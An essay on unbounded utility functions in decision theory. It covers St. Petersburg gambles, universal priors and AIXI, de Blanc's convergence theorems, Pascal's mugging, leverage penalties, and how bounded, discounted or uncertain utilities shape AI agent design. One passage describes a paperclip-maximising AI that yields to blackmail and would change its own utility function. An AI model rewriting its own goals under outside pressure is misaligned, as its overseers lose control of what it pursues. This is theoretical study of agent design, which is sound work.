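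EU(X) = P(E₁)EU(X given E₁) + P(E₂)EU(X given E₂) + …

We can group the outcomes by answer like this because the absolute values of all the terms have a finite sum. The same is true of Y, and both totals are finite, so we can subtract one from the other:

EU(X) − EU(Y) = P(E₁)[EU(X given E₁) − EU(Y given E₁)] + P(E₂)[EU(X given E₂) − EU(Y given E₂)] + …

If X is at least as good as Y given every answer, no term is negative, so X is at least as good overall. If X is also strictly better given some answer, that term is positive, so X is strictly better overall. This proves the Countable Sure Thing Principle without assuming that utility is bounded. The principle fails for Lin because both of her expected utilities are infinite, so she can't subtract one from the other.

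Suppose instead that Lin is certain both coins land heads two thirds of the time. Each ticket is then worth $4 to her. She goes to Long Beach, learns that ticket B pays $16, and swaps, because $116 is more than $4. She would have swapped whatever she learned, so learning the payoff doesn't change her plan.

Information is valuable to her again. If the other owner tells her what ticket A paid and then offers a swap with no payment, she will swap if it paid $2 and can keep it otherwise. There is a 2/3 chance that she swaps, which gains her $2 on average, so the information is worth about $1.33 in advance. In general, if an agent can choose between X and Y after learning something, choosing the better one each time is at least as good overall as always choosing X or always choosing Y. The absolute utility of the result is never more than the sum of the absolute utilities of X and Y, so if X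 and Y are integrable, this plan is too. We can repeat the argument from the last choice back to the first. An agent that makes finitely many choices, each from finitely many integrable options, therefore never needs to follow a dominated plan or pay to avoid free information.

An example from Arntzenius and colleagues shows how closely exploitation depends on infinite expected utility. One ticket pays 2ⁿ and the other 2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is 0, 1, 2 and so on, and either ticket is equally likely to be the better one. Each value of n is ¾ as probable as the one before. If ticket A pays 8, ticket B pays 16 with probability 3/7 or 4 with probability 4/7, an expected payout of about 9.14. Whatever one ticket pays, the other has a higher expected payout. An agent holding ticket A will therefore pay a cent to swap once it learns what A pays. If it then forgets this and learns what B pays, it will pay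 another cent to swap back, and finish with its original ticket and two cents less.

If the ratio is r instead of ¾ and ticket A pays more than 1, ticket B is worth (2r + ½)/(1 + r) times as much on average. This factor is greater than 1 only if r is greater than ½, and each ticket's expected payout is finite only if r is less than ½. So if the tickets have finite expected utility, the agent no longer wants to swap every time.

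The proof requires countable additivity. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God picks one planet from an infinite numbered list, with no planet more likely than another. An agent might think there is a ½ chance that the number is odd. But we can sort the planets into groups with one odd number and two even numbers, such as {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8} and {5, 10, 12}. If the agent learns which group contains the planet, it thinks the chance is only ⅓. It will therefore give up a little utility to exchange a utility of 0.4 for a bet that yields 1 if the number is odd, and give up a little more to change back once it learns the group. No utility here is above 1, so bounding utility wouldn't protect this agent.

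The proof doesn't rule out exploiting an agent with McGee's bets if the agent decides on each bet separately. If the agent is certain that it will accept all the other bets, accepting the remaining one gives it −1, and refusing gives it an expected −2. Both options are integrable, so it accepts. But this requires infinitely many choices, and Eve's case shows that bounded utility doesn't generally protect an agent from exploitation through infinitely many choices.

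### Whether an offer can create the belief

To exploit Lin, someone has to make her believe in the tickets, but the tickets don't have to be real. In the second story, the other owner collects $50 without flipping a coin. So it might seem that anyone could exploit an agent with unbounded utility with a convincing enough offer.

This won't work on an agent whose utility is integrable and that updates its probabilities in the standard way. Hearing the offer is an event with positive probability, so the agent's expected utility stays finite after it updates. The same is true if the stranger also shows it a contract and pays out on a thousand practice games. To create a divergent option, the stranger would have to persuade the agent to abandon its original probabilities rather than update them.

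However, an agent that already assigns any nonzero probability to receiving a genuine St. Petersburg ticket has a problem even if nobody offers it anything.

Integrable utility protects an agent from a certain loss, but she may still accept an almost certain loss for a small chance of a large prize. Suppose both of Lin's tickets are for fair-coin gambles truncated after 1,000 flips, so that each is worth $1,000 to her. She still goes to Long Beach, and keeps ticket A unless ticket B pays at least $1,024. She therefore has a 511 in 512 chance of coming home with her old ticket and $50 less. She goes because the 1 in 512 chance of switching raises her expected value from $1,000 to about $1,939.

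## Whether an agent can rule out lotteries of infinite expected utility

An agent whose utility fits its beliefs avoids the problems Lin raises, but only because it is certain that it will never face a St. Petersburg gamble. An agent that follows a well-known model of ideal reasoning cannot have that certainty, because the model assigns some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could describe. If the agent's utility function is unbounded and a program could calculate it, the expected utility of every option diverges.

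### Universal priors

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent has before it sees any evidence. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for an agent that assumes only that some computer program generates its observations. The programs are written in 0s and 1s, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. A program with N digits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴺ, the chance of writing it by flipping a fair coin for each digit. A 10-digit program therefore has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and a 20-digit program about 1 in a million. The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis, K, is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so the hypothesis has a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ.

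Priors of this kind are called universal priors. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, uses one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as maximising expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. No computer could run AIXI, but it gives researchers a precise standard for an agent that can learn anything a computer can simulate.

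Such an agent can learn so much because its prior dominates every computable theory. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines domination. One set of probabilities dominates another if it gives every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction, above zero, of the probability the other gives it. But if some computable theory predicts a St. Petersburg gamble, a universal prior then includes at least a fixed fraction of that gamble, and any such fraction of an infinite expected utility is infinite.

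The weights depend on the programming language, but changing the language changes them by at most a fixed factor, which can't make an infinite sum finite. The choice of language can matter a great deal in other ways. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two examples of universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

### Short programs for huge utilities

Suppose an agent's utility function is computable and has no upper limit. For each positive integer m, there is a program that goes through the possible outcomes one by one, calculates their utilities, and generates the first outcome worth at least 2ᵐ. The search always ends, because utility has no upper limit. It may take longer than the age of the universe, but a universal prior depends on a program's length, not its running time.

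The instructions are the same for every m, so they take a fixed number of digits. The program also has to contain m and mark where m ends, which it can do by writing each binary digit of m twice, followed by 01. This takes about 2 log₂ m digits, plus a few more that can be counted with the instructions in a constant k. The program's weight is therefore at least 2⁻ᵏ/m², which falls much more slowly than 2ᵐ rises.

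| m | Weight, as a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ | Utility (at least) | Weight × utility, as a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/100 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1/400 | 1,048,576 | 2,621 |
| 50 | 1/2,500 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 1/10,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

If the fixed instructions take 1,000 digits, 2⁻ᵏ is about 10⁻³⁰¹. But every program from m = 1,020 onwards adds more than 1 to the agent's expected utility, so the sum is infinite.

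Evidence doesn't help an agent rule out these lotteries. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished draft, describes such a program for an agent that values long happy lives. The program contains a record of everything the agent has observed so far. It reproduces those observations, then calculates an enormous number from m and simulates a happy life that many times. The record may make k huge, but k is the same for every m. Since the program simulates these lives whatever the agent does, every option has infinite expected utility.

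A prior that also penalised running time would help this particular agent. Suppose we divide a program's weight by the number of steps it runs for, and each simulated life takes at least one step. The expected number of lives is then no more than the sum of the original weights, which is at most 1. But this prior also heavily penalises quantum mechanics, which seems to need a huge number of steps on an ordinary computer. It also doesn't help an agent that values things a computer can generate quickly, such as one that assigns utility 2ᵐ to being shown the number m.

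### De Blanc's theorems

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a more general result. In his model, the agent enters a whole number into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back, which determines its utility. It has already tried finitely many inputs. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that agrees with the results so far.
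- There is a computable way to calculate, from any program for such a function, a positive number that is no greater than the function's probability. The probabilities themselves needn't be computable.
- There is an unbounded computable function that is never greater than the absolute value of the agent's utility.

Under such a prior, if a computable utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of any untried input is a series that doesn't converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

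The second assumption allows probabilities to fall much faster than 2⁻ᴺ, so utilities that only double might grow too slowly to offset them. De Blanc therefore uses a sequence B(n), the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the input in question. Like the Busy Beaver numbers, which grow too fast for any program to calculate them all, B(n) exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a record, there is an environment that fits the agent's data and then searches for an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the record. The lower limit on these environments' probabilities falls at a computable rate. Infinitely often, the utility is large enough to offset the low probability, so infinitely many terms have an absolute value of at least 1.

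*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, like AIXI, and whose utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its observations. The prior must satisfy the same two conditions, now for computable environments. Utility must also be "computably unbounded from above", which means that for every whole number n, a program can find the beginning of an observation sequence that fits what the agent has already seen and guarantees a utility of at least n. The expected utility of every policy is then undefined or +∞. If utility is instead unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is undefined or −∞, and if utility is unbounded in both directions, expected utility is undefined.

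De Blanc considers his most questionable assumption to be that an agent's utility depends only on its observations, which is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families. But the argument from short programs does not need this assumption if the programs describe whole worlds and the agent can compute how good each world is.

An unbounded utility function can still fit a universal prior if no program can find the outcomes that the agent values most. For example, for each n, an agent could assign a utility of 2ⁿ to one outcome with a probability below 4⁻ⁿ, and 0 to all other outcomes. The expected utility is finite, as in the earlier example with prizes worth 2ⁿ. No program can list these outcomes, because if a program could compute the nth outcome from n, the prior would give that outcome a probability of at least some positive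 constant divided by n², which is far more than 4⁻ⁿ for large n.

De Blanc's example of such a function is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's observations. This works for the sample prior in his paper, which gives the ith program on a list a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, but not for the usual weights. There are 2ʲ numbers with j + 1 binary digits, and each has a weight of at least about 2⁻ʲ/j², up to a constant factor. At least half of them have a complexity of j − 1 or more. Together they add at least an amount roughly proportional to 1/j to the expected utility, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. So with the usual weights, the function has to grow more slowly than complexity.

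### Universal agents with other goals

Researchers who give AIXI other goals have usually chosen bounded utility functions. For example, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) limits utility to values between 0 and 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to allow as wide a class of utility functions as possible. Their agent's utility can depend on its whole history of actions and observations, but it must be continuous, which means that as the agent gets further into an infinite history, the range of utilities it could still end up with shrinks towards the utility of that history.

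Wyeth and Hutter use continuity to show that a best policy exists, but continuity also forces utility to be bounded. At each step, the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations. If utility had no upper limit, then it would also have no upper limit among the histories that begin with at least one of the possible first steps. The same would be true of at least one second step after that, and so on. Together, these steps form an infinite history along which the agent can always still reach arbitrarily high utility. Continuity requires the range of utilities still possible to shrink towards zero as a history gets longer, and along this history it never does.

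Continuity excludes some bounded utility functions too. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent that first takes a certain action at time t receives 1 − 1/t. The agent therefore has no best option, as with the genie that offers 1 − 1/k.

Under a universal prior, the probabilities for the agent's next observation can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output and no algorithm can identify all of them. Some researchers have treated the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it instead as ignorance about what comes next, and calculate expected utility as if the worst possible continuation followed. This pessimism wouldn't make the sum in the table finite, because the programs in the table can go on producing output forever and so keep their full weights.

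### Considering fewer possibilities

Several commenters on Christiano's posts suggested that an agent should consider only finitely many possibilities. Every utility function fits such beliefs, but the agent's choices then depend heavily on which possibilities it considers. If it considers the programs in the table up to m = 100, adding m = 101 almost doubles its expected utility. If the largest prizes depend on different actions, each added possibility can reverse the agent's decision without any new evidence. And if the truth isn't among the possibilities it considers, the agent can't learn it by updating its probabilities, because updating never raises a probability from zero.

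Another suggestion relies on physics. If a region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, and the agent can affect only a finite region before the universe runs down, then it can bring about only finitely many outcomes, and its utility is bounded. But high confidence in this physics is not enough, because the argument requires the agent to be certain of it.

Christiano isn't certain that an agent can rule out these lotteries. He thinks that some universes with 3↑↑↑3 people are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than ours. (3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes.) He gives at least a 5% chance to a civilisation that lasts extraordinarily long by using almost no energy, which could mean more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as many happy lives as he would otherwise expect. He also suggests a 20% chance that the universe is far larger than the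 part we can reach. Combining possibilities like these increases the population by more than it reduces the probability, so even without anyone offering a gamble, the expected number of people seems to have no limit.

### Pascal's mugging and the leverage penalty

An agent could lower the probabilities of the hypotheses with the most at stake instead of excluding them. The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Nick Bostrom later developed. A stranger asks for $5 and threatens to kill 3↑↑↑3 people with powers from outside our universe if he doesn't get it. The threat is finite, but "3↑↑↑3" is so short that the size of the number hardly lowers the threat's probability under a universal prior. If the victim's utility is proportional to the number of lives, refusing loses much more expected utility than handing over $5.

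An AI agent could face the same threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and a blackmailer who threatens to eradicate paperclips throughout an infinite universe. A probability of 10⁻¹² that the threat is real is enough to make the AI give in. The AI might therefore want to change its utility function so that such threats no longer work.

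The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to consider the threat much less probable than its short description implies. If one person decides the fate of N others, someone who could have been any of the people involved should assign a probability of only about 1/N to being the one who decides. With this leverage penalty, a universal prior gives a hypothesis with N lives at stake a weight of 2⁻ᴷ/N. Each hypothesis then contributes only 2⁻ᴷ to the expected number of lives, and these contributions add up to no more than 1.

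This doesn't contradict de Blanc's theorems, even though every computable environment in his model can keep a positive probability. The theorems require a computable positive lower bound on the probabilities. We can't compute one here, because finding a program's penalty means running the program to see what is at stake, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish. However, a single hypothesis that contains the whole St. Petersburg gamble contributes infinite expected utility at any positive weight, so the agent has to discard that hypothesis or penalise each of the gamble's outcomes separately.

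A leverage penalty makes an agent very hard to convince that it can help a vast number of people. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) for $5. An agent that gives this a probability below one in a googolplex will apparently still disbelieve him after he snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so the agent would need about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits to take the offer seriously. Human senses deliver only a few million bits per second. The agent would also have to reject any theory of physics that allowed it to help so many people, however good the experiments were.

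But the agent can act on the offer without believing it. Suppose it sees evidence that is a million times more likely if the stranger is honest than if he is lying. The probability that he is honest rises from about 1/N to about 1,000,000/N. The expected number of lives at stake is N times this probability, so it rises from about 1 to about a million, however large N is. The agent acts as if a million lives were at stake, while remaining almost certain that none are. Yudkowsky found this unsatisfactory, but he knew of no better prior than one that penalises both complexity and leverage.

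Hanson's argument also requires that the agent could have been one of those affected. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* notes that a hypothesis could instead contain huge numbers of beings that matter morally but never make decisions. It would then be no coincidence that the agent is the one who decides. The argument also does not protect a paperclip maximiser, since it could never have been a paperclip.

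Even if everyone affected is a copy of the agent, the penalty may not be enough. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* imagines universes with more and more copies. Suppose the agent is deciding what all its copies should do, and let N be 3↑↑↑3:

1. There is one honest mugger, who controls N lives. The agent should pay.
2. There are N copies of the agent, and all the muggers they meet are liars. This is much more likely, and paying would cost a great many copies $5 each, so the agent shouldn't pay.
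3. There are N² copies, and N of them meet honest muggers, who each control N lives. Only 1 copy in N has this influence, as the leverage penalty requires, but there are N² lives at stake. The agent should pay.
4. There are N² copies, and all the muggers are liars. The agent shouldn't pay.

The next universe has N³ copies, and so on. The recommendation depends on which universe the agent considers last and never settles, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. The penalty limits how much influence each copy is likely to have, but not the number of copies.

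A commenter on Christiano's follow-up described a stricter penalty, based on the difference between the best and worst expected utility that any policy could achieve under a hypothesis. This would account for the combined influence of all the copies, but the commenter doubted that it would be useful.

### Penalising whole universes

Another commenter suggested avoiding Christiano's original proofs with a leverage penalty. Christiano replied that his argument is most relevant to the utility of whole universes, for which such a penalty makes no sense. It may be very unlikely that one person's decision affects 3↑↑↑3 people. But if a universe can contain that many people, they can also be eating sandwiches and making ordinary decisions. Just as much is at stake in that universe, even though nobody in it has unusual influence.

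The commenter asked how anyone could learn that 3↑↑↑3 happy people depended on a single choice. Christiano answered that we could learn it the same way we might learn that 10¹⁰⁰ future people depend on ours. He thinks it plausible that a universe with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake would also contain roughly that many people who mistakenly believed they were making the crucial choice. Their mistakes would lose about as much value as was at stake in the real choice. People should therefore prioritize the possibility that their choice is crucial only if they have ordinary evidence that they live at a crucial time. This leads to much the same practical advice as a leverage penalty, without making large universes improbable.

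After this, the commenter relied less on explicit penalties and suggested that a better theory of how agents reason about their own place in the world might make long St. Petersburg games less probable than their short descriptions suggest. The commenter also saw a possible hint in physics, where space may be infinite but most of it is out of reach, and computers may be able to run on almost no energy but errors accumulate. Christiano's point that expected utility might already diverge under our actual beliefs shifted the commenter's view a little, but didn't settle the matter.

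Christiano would rather change the utilities than apply a penalty, which keeps the value of each life the same and makes large universes less probable. Between two equally simple universes of sizes 10²⁰ and 10³⁰, he might care twice as much about the larger one, or only 1.000001 times as much, but not 10¹⁰ times. So he cares less about each life in a larger universe.

### When a penalty and a bound give the same preferences

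In Jeffrey's theory, these two approaches can describe the same preferences. None of these authors gives the following derivation, which requires only Bolker's uniqueness theorem.

Let Q be a prior, V a nonnegative utility function with no upper limit, and c a positive constant. One agent, the penaliser, keeps V as its utility function but divides each outcome's probability under Q by 1 + cV, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The other agent, the bounder, keeps Q as its prior but has the utility function W = V/(1 + cV), which is always less than 1/c.

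For any proposition A, let w be the bounder's expected utility given A. We can now calculate the penaliser's expected utility given A:

1. Before rescaling, the penalised probability of each outcome is Q/(1 + cV). This equals Q(1 − cW), so the penalised probability of A is Q(A)(1 − cw).
2. Multiplying each penalised probability by V gives QV/(1 + cV), which is QW. Over all the outcomes in A, this adds up to Q(A)w.
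3. Dividing the second total by the first gives w/(1 − cw). The rescaling cancels out.

Since w/(1 − cw) rises whenever w does, the two agents rank all propositions in the same order. (The step from one agent to the other is one of Bolker's fractional linear transformations.)

For example, let Q(n) = 2⁻ⁿ, V = 2ⁿ and c = 1. Without a penalty, this is the St. Petersburg gamble.

| n | Q | V | Penalised prior | W |
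|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.708 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.212 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 0.059 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 0.016 | 0.941 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 0.000004 | 0.999 |

The penaliser's overall expected utility is about 3.25, and the bounder's is about 0.76. These agree with the formula, because 3.25/(1 + 3.25) ≈ 0.76.

The agents can have the same preferences despite very different beliefs. Suppose that, after seeing the same evidence, the bounder thinks a universe is equally likely to have a V of 1 or of a trillion, while the penaliser thinks the chance of a trillion is only about 1 in 500 billion. Both consider this prospect almost exactly as good as an outcome with a V of 3. An agent that refuses to believe the mugger may therefore have the same preferences as one that believes him but limits how much any number of lives can matter.

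Someone who objects that the penaliser's beliefs are unreasonable and someone who objects that the bounder cares too little about large numbers may therefore be criticising the same preferences. To tell which description is right, we would need to know how probable the agent considers large universes, as in Joyce's ranking of confidence. If only preferences matter, defenders of unbounded utility gain nothing from this kind of penalty that they wouldn't get from a bound.

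The equivalence between a penalty and a bound applies only to penalties based on the total value of an outcome, while Hanson's is based on one person's influence. It also fails if utility is unbounded both above and below. An agent with such a utility function can still make its expected utility finite by dividing its probabilities by 1 + c|V|, but as in Broome's example, no bounded utility function can represent the resulting preferences.

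The derivation also assumes that the agents have Jeffrey-Bolker preferences. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, they would also have to rank lotteries whose odds someone else has fixed. Suppose both can choose between outcome 2 in the table for certain and an even chance of outcome 1 or outcome 3. The penaliser values the gamble at 5 and the sure thing at 4, so it gambles. The bounder values them at 0.78 and 0.80, so it chooses the sure thing. In Jeffrey's theory, the two agents assign different probabilities. If the bounder thinks outcomes 1 and 3 are equally likely given some proposition, the penaliser thinks outcome 1 has a 3/4 chance and outcome 3 a 1/4 chance. The penaliser values that gamble at 3.5, so both agents choose the sure thing.

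## What a bounded utility costs, and the choices for AI designers

If utility is bounded, every lottery has a finite expected utility, whatever the agent believes. But an agent that already has a lot will refuse small risks, even for prizes vastly better than what it has.

Suppose an agent values x years of happy life at u(x) = x/(x + 100), which rises with every extra year but never reaches 1. It values a certain 900 years at 900/1,000 = 0.9. A gamble with an 89% chance of a longer life and an 11% chance of immediate death is worth less than 0.89, however long that life is, so the agent keeps its 900 years. If the chance of the longer life were 91%, the agent would take the gamble for anything over 9,000 years. At 90.1% it would need more than 90,000 years, and at 90% no number of years would be enough.

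For small stakes, the agent behaves quite normally. It will trade one sure year for any chance above 50.5% of two years. Replacing the 100 in the formula with a trillion would keep its behavior normal up to much higher stakes, but it would still refuse to give up 9 trillion sure years for an 89% chance of anything.

### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that other ways of evaluating gambles have consequences that look just as bad. In their story, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap he offers again multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. If you accept 50,000 swaps, you will almost certainly die that night.

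| Deal | Years | Probability | Expected utility if utility equals years | Expected utility if u(x) = x/(x + 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.0908 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.9064 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 99,501 | 0.99402 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.994 | 994,015 | 0.99392 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.368 | 3.7 × 10⁹⁹⁹ | 0.368 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

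An agent whose utility equals the number of years accepts every offer, because each one multiplies its expected utility by 9.99. The agent with bounded utility accepts five offers and refuses the sixth. It values deal 5 at 0.994016, but the sixth ticket has only a 0.994015 probability of working, so no number of years on that ticket would make the agent accept it.

A logarithmic utility function is a compromise that works against some of the devil's offers but not others. If utility is log₁₀(x + 1), each tenfold increase in years adds about one unit, and the agent stops after roughly a thousand deals. But if the devil uses Menger's method and squares the number of years on each new ticket, the agent never stops accepting.

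Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good gambles are must have at least one of three properties:

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff and any probability above zero, that probability of some larger finite payoff is better than the first payoff for certain.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" reduction in probability, there is a payoff and a slight reduction in its probability that no larger finite payoff can make up for.
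- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof starts with a theory that isn't timid, meaning that a larger payoff can always make up for a slight reduction in probability. A finite number of slight reductions leads from certainty to any probability above zero, with a larger payoff at each step to make up for the reduction. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble in this series is better than the sure payoff at the start, so the theory is reckless.

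Utility doesn't appear in this proof, but for an agent that maximises expected utility, recklessness means utility has no upper limit, and timidity means it has one. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it's fair to treat their argument as a reason to be more confident in rejecting it.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that formal decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. This may be right for a person on a deathbed. But someone who builds an agent to follow a formal theory still has to decide what the agent will do when the theory gives a bad answer.

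### Further costs of timidity and recklessness

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid agents also have to make stranger choices than refusing the sixth ticket. That refusal may seem a minor drawback, since 100,000 years is already a long time.

Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and if it wins, a machine saves 1,000 lives. A second machine would save 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of partly failing and saving only 999. It seems much better. A third, with the same chance of failure, would save 100,000 lives, or 998 if it partly fails. If each new machine saves ten times as many lives when it works and one fewer when it fails, the sequence eventually reaches a machine that saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, or none if it fails. Together, the steps exchange a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives for a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³. An agent too timid to accept that exchange must reject one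 of the steps. At that step, it cares more about a 0.1% chance of saving one extra life than about a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many lives.

Bounded utility can also make an agent's choices depend on things it can't affect. Suppose u(x) = x/(x + 100) is now the value of x good lives. Creating 100 good lives adds 0.5 if the universe is otherwise empty, but only 0.009 if a distant galaxy already contains 900. An agent that doesn't know how many lives there are elsewhere will therefore give extra weight to the possibility that there are few.

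This can lead a timid agent to gamble on unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that the past was just as happy, but can't rule out that an earlier generation forged the records to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are genuine. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are forged. A timid agent may choose the second policy because, if the past was happy, the world's value is already so close to the upper limit that further benefits add very little.

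A lower limit on utility seems even harder to defend. Suppose x years of torture have a utility of −x/(x + 100). Then 900 years of torture has a utility of −0.9, while an 89% chance of any longer period, with no torture otherwise, has an expected utility above −0.89. The agent therefore prefers an 89% chance of a trillion years of torture to 900 years for certain. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of lower limits because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

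An agent with unbounded utility doesn't avoid the dilemma by treating probabilities differently. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious agent can treat a probability p as a smaller number r(p), but a large enough payoff still makes up for this as long as r(p) is above zero. Another approach ignores a gamble's best and worst results, except to break ties, when their probability is below a threshold such as 1 in 100,000. But then the agent would never prefer 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below that threshold to one life with a probability just above it.

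Recklessness also causes problems, even without a St. Petersburg gamble. If a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than any sure payoff, then the same chance of an infinite life is too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is nearly certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. If it is reckless, it will probably use almost all its resources to look for one instead of building a utopia. It becomes more confident that it will find nothing as the search goes on, but it stops only if it becomes completely certain.

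### Is the utility function up for grabs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to bound utility just to avoid trouble. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he answers McGee's argument about exploitation by writing, "The utility function is not up for grabs." Rationality is supposed to help agents get what they want, so if a theory makes them lose, they should change the theory, not what they want. Arntzenius and colleagues also support his position, because they think Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases.

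To show that his own utility is unbounded, Yudkowsky describes a choice between two gambles. The first gives an 80.0001% chance of living N years. The second gives an 80% chance of living forever and a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex of years. He says he would not prefer the first gamble for any finite N, and that this implies his utility function is unbounded.

His preference isn't enough to show that his utility is unbounded, because a bounded function can produce the same preference. Suppose living N years is worth N/(N + 100) and living forever is worth 2. The first gamble is always worth less than 0.81, while the second is worth more than 1.6. If the utility of N years grows without limit and living forever has a real-number value, the first gamble becomes better once N is large enough. So his preference requires eternal life to be either infinitely good or better than every finite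 life by a clear margin. Better evidence for unbounded utility would be a willingness to trade any finite life for a tiny chance of a long enough finite one.

The broader objection doesn't depend on this example. The usual reply to it is that bounding utility needn't change which outcomes an agent prefers. Since x/(x + 100) always rises with x, the agent always prefers a longer life to a shorter one. More generally, we can turn any unbounded utility function into a bounded one that ranks outcomes in the same order. This changes only the agent's attitude to risk. Beckstead and Thomas note that even if the value of outcomes has no upper limit, the utility that determines choices between gambles can have one.

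This shows that someone can love life without limit and still have bounded utility, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's utility is bounded. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a utility function only describes preferences among lotteries, so changing an agent's attitude to risk changes its preferences. A bounded function would misdescribe someone who would accept all the devil's offers. But you could more easily be wrong about whether you would accept the thirty-thousandth offer than about whether you prefer a longer life to a shorter one.

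### Bounding the reward, the horizon or the prior

A designer who builds an expected-utility agent has to choose its utility function or a process that will produce one. The results here concern idealised agents that follow a theory exactly. They don't show that any deployed AI system has a utility function, bounded or otherwise.

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to maximise the total. Many designs, including AIXI, limit the reward for each step, for example to between 0 and 1. Rewards can still add up to infinity over an endless future, so designers often discount them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward t steps away counts for 0.99ᵗ times as much as a reward now, and the total can't exceed

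1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

Discounting alone would not be enough. If rewards could grow by 2% per step, they would outpace the discount factor of 0.99, because 1.02 × 0.99 is greater than 1.

Discounting also makes the agent impatient. With these numbers, it prefers a single reward of 1 now to a reward of 1 on every step forever, starting 459 steps from now. The bound makes it timid as well. If it expects a total of 99, it will refuse any plan with more than a 1% chance of yielding nothing.

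A finite horizon is an alternative to discounting. An agent that counts only the next million steps treats them all equally and can't get a total above a million. But it would sacrifice everything after those steps for the slightest gain during them. Restricting the prior, for example with a leverage penalty, doesn't change the utility function but makes it hard to convince the agent that the stakes are enormous.

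Designers may also want an agent to be uncertain about what is valuable. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can make it reckless. Suppose it has some confidence in several theories of value, each of which ranks simple gambles by the expected value of its own utility function. The agent also maximises expected utility, and it prefers one gamble to another if at least one theory ranks the first higher and none ranks it lower. By Harsanyi's theorem, its utility function must be

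u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where every α is positive. If one theory's utility function has no upper limit, then neither does the agent's, except in unusual cases where the theories cancel out. Giving the theory a tiny weight doesn't help. The designer could bound each theory's utility function separately, or have the agent follow only the theory it is most confident in.

### Preferences about events

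Designers could also do without a function that assigns a utility to every complete world. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, utility is a function of worlds, and a program can calculate this function as accurately as we like.

A program that calculates utility must give its answer after reading finitely many digits of a world's description, so the remaining digits can't make much difference. If the descriptions are endless strings of 0s and 1s, requiring such a program forces utility to be bounded, for the same reason that continuity did for Wyeth and Hutter's agent.

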